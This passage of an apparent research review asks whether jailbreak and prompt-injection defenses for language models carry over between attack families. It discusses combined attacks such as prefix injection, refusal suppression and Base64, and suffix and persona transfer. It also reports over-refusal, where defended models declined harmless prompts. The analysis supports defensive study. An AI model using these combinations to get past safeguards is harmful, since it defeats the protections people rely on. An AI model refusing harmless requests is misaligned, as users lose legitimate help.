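Accuracy varied more within Fomin's categories than between them. With each dataset held out in turn, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent but classified only 63.1% of the prompts in BIPIA correctly, although both datasets contain injections. Among jailbreaks, accuracy was 78.6% on WildJailbreak and 55.8% on a multilingual dataset. On a small Qwen model, the probe caught none of InjecAgent's attacks.

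The label "an instruction in a slot reserved for data" is narrow enough to predict carry-over for a defense that distinguishes data slots from other slots. "A user's instruction that contradicts a written rule" is moderately predictive. "Encoding" might be useful if it covered only codes the model can read, but the prediction would still depend on whether the defense acts after decoding. "Role-play" predicts little until someone specifies which part of the prompt makes the model comply. The broader labels, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, are probably too wide to predict much by themselves.

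### When an attack combines two mechanisms

Many real jailbreaks have more than one label. Timm and colleagues warn that combining techniques often makes them more effective, and recommend testing combinations as well as individual techniques.

A defense against one ingredient stops the whole attack only if the attack needs that ingredient. Wei and colleagues' combination of prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4, while Base64 alone succeeded on 34%. Suppose a defense made the model completely ignore the prefix injection and refusal suppression instructions but did nothing about Base64. The combination would still succeed about 34% of the time, so carry-over would be only 0.39.

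One attack technique can also disable the defense against another. A model trained to put system rules above the user's instructions can apply those rules to an encoded request only if it decodes the request and detects the conflict. Protection measured on plain English could disappear when an attacker adds a cipher.

Training a defense on attacks that combine Base64 with an order not to refuse doesn't necessarily teach it to resist each one separately. If every training example contains both, the defense can stop them all by learning to reject Base64. It would then do very well on new examples of the same combination, but an order not to refuse would still work as well as before in plain text.

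## Has any study compared the two predictors directly?

A limited search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that measures both semantic similarity and shared mechanism and tests which better predicts how well a defense transfers between attack families, though one may exist. Obidov and colleagues come close on the defense side. They trained AttentionSwitch on one attack family at a time and tested it on others, but that experiment includes no measure of how similar the families are.

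The closest studies measure similarity, but they examine other kinds of transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines how suffixes transfer from one harmful request to another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines how jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) examines how defenses transfer, but between models rather than between attack families.

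### Suffixes moved between requests

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They did this on four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each combination, they measured the cosine similarity between the suffix's original request and the new one, once with a separate text-embedding model and once with the target model's own activations.

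Similarity between the two requests slightly raised the odds of a successful transfer. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds by 1.04 to 1.25 when measured with text embeddings, and by 1.06 to 1.92 with activations. Similarity explained at most 0.6% of the variance with text embeddings and 4.8% with activations. When the statistical model also allowed for differences between requests and between suffixes, it explained 61% to 79%. So how easy a request is to jailbreak and how strong a suffix is matter far more than how alike the two requests are.

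The mechanism measure is what they call the suffix push, or how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing:

push = a(request) · r − a(request + suffix) · r

where a is the vector of activations and r is the refusal direction. An earlier version of the paper put similarity and push into the same regression, along with two other properties of the activations. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison. The middle columns show how much one standard deviation of each predictor multiplied the odds of transfer, and the last column shows how well the regression fitted without and with similarity (0 means the predictors are useless):

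| Model | Similarity (activations) | Suffix push | Fit without → with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.06 | 10.9 | 0.28 → 0.288 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.67 | 2.5 | 0.069 → 0.117 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.30 (not significant) | 5.4 | 0.21 → 0.227 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.52 | 2.4 | 0.13 → 0.140 |

Push was the stronger predictor on all four models. Vicuna is a partial exception, because push by itself had almost no relationship with transfer there, and adding similarity improved the fit a lot. The earlier version used only one suffix per request on Vicuna and Llama 2, so those results are less reliable. The overall conclusion was the same in the later version, which used 100 suffixes per request on every model.

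This result does not establish that mechanism is a better predictor than similarity, because the comparison favored push. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured push on the same combination of request and suffix whose outcome they wanted to predict. Similarity uses only the two requests, so a researcher can calculate it before trying the suffix. Push is also very close to the outcome, since moving the activations away from refusal is nearly the same as getting the model not to refuse. A fairer test would measure push on the original request and use it to predict success on the new one.

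The study also uses the wrong kind of similarity for predicting whether a defense carries over, because it compares harmful requests, such as one about hacking and one about fraud, rather than attacks. All the attacks are GCG suffixes, which look alike and presumably exploit the same brittleness. The result is good evidence that a suffix doesn't depend much on the topic it was made for. It provides little evidence about whether a defense trained on suffixes would stop role-play, and the study tested no defenses.

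Differences in strength can also mislead in tests of defenses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* took the final prompts from searches against seven defenses and scored every defense on all of them. The defense being attacked accounted for 97.7% of the variation in success, and the search that produced the prompts accounted for 0.7%. Without the guard model, which stopped nearly everything, the figures were 66.7% and 8.5%. These figures come from a single run. The success of the same prompts against several defenses doesn't necessarily mean that the defenses share a weakness, because four of the seven don't change what the attacker is attacking, so the searches had nothing specific to those defenses to exploit.

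### Jailbreaks moved between models

Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, sampling ten responses to each prompt. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score from the judge, and counted it as successful if the best of the ten responses scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

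To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in either

Using harmless prompts to measure similarity keeps the result separate from anything the models learned about refusing. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

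They also tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks transferred better after the training in all three pairs tested. This is decent evidence for a causal link, though imitation could also change things other than the measured similarity.

The 2026 conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation may be that some models couldn't read the ciphers and so couldn't be jailbroken by them, since eight of the 20 models have 3 billion parameters or fewer. The gap in transfer may therefore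 reflect differences in ability as much as differences in mechanism.

"Shared representations" should also be read narrowly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) built attacks directly in the activations of language models. These attacks jailbroke the models they were built for but failed on others. That is compatible with Angell and colleagues' results, because they measured only which prompts are close together. Two models can arrange prompts in the same way along quite different directions, so a vector that works in one needn't work in the other.

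None of this shows whether two attack families exploit the same weakness. If a persona prompt works on both Llama and Qwen, the two models share a weakness, but a cipher may exploit a different one. A researcher could use the same kind of data to check whether two attacks tend to succeed on the same models, after controlling for each attack's strength and each model's robustness. Attacks whose success rates rise and fall together across models would be better candidates for a shared mechanism than attacks that only share a label.

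### Defenses moved between models

Helm and colleagues did something similar with categories of harmful request. They collected responses from 82 models to 2,622 prompts, each the final message of a multi-turn attack in *MultiBreak*. They embedded the responses and treated two models as close if the embeddings of their responses to the same prompts were close. This produces a separate map of which models behave alike for each category of prompts.

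They then compared the categories in two ways, by the similarity of their attack texts and of their maps. A Mantel test, which correlates two tables of distances between the same items, gave a correlation of 0.649. Categories with similar wording therefore tend to separate the models in similar ways.

The 11 harmful categories are topics such as adult content, hate speech and cybercrime. They describe what the attacker wants rather than how the attack works, so the correlation doesn't show whether role-play and encoding attacks behave alike, and it can't favor semantic similarity over shared mechanism. The correlation is also only loosely tied to specific harms, since maps built from harmless prompts predicted how easily a model could be jailbroken about as well as those from a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues think the maps capture a model's general behavior.

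The defense was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. Helm and colleagues tried 220 such examples on each of 23 models, chose the one that worked best for each, and moved it to other models. On 30 target models, they compared two ways of choosing where to take the defense from:

| Source of the defense | Fall in attack success, keyword judge | Fall in attack success, language-model judge |
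|---|---|---|
| The model that behaves most alike | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| A model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

Choosing by behavior has a real but small advantage, especially with the language-model judge. That judge is probably better than the keyword judge, because the keyword judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Protection also fell steadily as models became less alike, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.82. But Helm and colleagues calculated these from ten averages, which hides most of the scatter between individual models.

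Over-refusal is a bigger problem. When the 23 models were each given their own best example, the share of harmless prompts they answered fell from 73% to 41% according to the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% according to the other judge. On new attacks, attack success fell by about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose. Much of what transferred between models may therefore have been a general readiness to refuse.

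A single example about economic exploitation would have been the best choice for about 40% of the target models, even though the test attacks were spread evenly over all 11 topics. This also suggests that protection doesn't depend on similar topics, because if it did, an example from one topic shouldn't do so well on the rest. An example that makes a model refuse almost anything would do well on all of them.

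Similarity between models doesn't always predict how well a detector transfers either. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained jailbreak detectors on one model's output and tested them on another's. A detector trained on a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.95 on a slightly larger Qwen but 0.52, close to chance, on Gemma. Yet a detector trained on distilgpt2, a much older model, reached 0.82 on Gemma.

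### Why meaning and mechanism go together

Semantic similarity and shared mechanism are hard to separate in existing collections of attacks, because an attack usually exploits a weakness through its wording. For example, a prompt that assigns a persona has to describe it, and one that forbids refusals has to include that instruction. Many prompts in these collections come from a few templates filled with different requests, so prompts from the same family share both wording and mechanism. Researchers also often label the families by appearance.

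Measurements show that the two predictors overlap. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) found that the difference in meaning between a plain request and its jailbroken version is enough to sort attacks by method. *Jailbreak steering generalization* reports that jailbreak vectors inside Vicuna 13B cluster by semantic categories such as personas, fiction and style.

A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that

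carry-over = b × similarity + c × shared mechanism + other causes

with all three quantities scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and with a correlation of ρ between similarity and mechanism. A researcher who measures only similarity will on average estimate its effect as b + cρ. If similarity has no effect at all (b = 0), mechanism has an effect of 0.5 and ρ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.4. The researcher would report a clear effect of similarity where there is none. Measuring only mechanism gives c + bρ, so the same mistake is just as easy in the other direction.

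Measuring both predictors solves this in principle, but it takes more data. If the correlation between them is ρ, the researcher needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many pairs of attacks to get the same precision as with uncorrelated predictors. That is about 2.8 times as many when ρ is 0.8 and 10 times as many when it is 0.95. Measurement error can also distort the comparison, because the estimated effect of the more accurately measured predictor tends to include some of the other's effect. Text embeddings are poor at comparing ciphers, and taxonomies classify mechanisms differently, so the predictor that appears stronger could easily be the one the researcher measured better.

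*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, draws an inference that runs into this problem. It tested six defenses on six models against attacks that work through meaning instead of odd strings of tokens. Safety training was the strongest defense against single messages but didn't carry over across attack types. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and compares the responses, made attacks on Phi-4 14% more successful. The paper traces each failure to an assumption behind the defense and argues that the failures were predictable from theory. This mechanism-based explanation may well be right, but similarity alone would have predicted much the same failures, because a persuasive paragraph also reads nothing like a string of random tokens.

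This problem affects the three transfer studies differently. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues avoid it by using a single attack method, so their result can't be extended to other attack families. Angell and colleagues' persona prompts and ciphers differ in both wording and mechanism, so either difference could explain why one transfers better than the other. Helm and colleagues sorted prompts only by topic, and attackers may favor different tactics for different topics. If they do, some of the 0.649 correlation could come from shared mechanisms, and we can't tell how much from the topic labels.

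Testing more attacks of the usual kind won't help much, since most will have the same overlap. The two-by-two design would remove the overlap, but someone would have to write many pairs of attacks specifically for the study.
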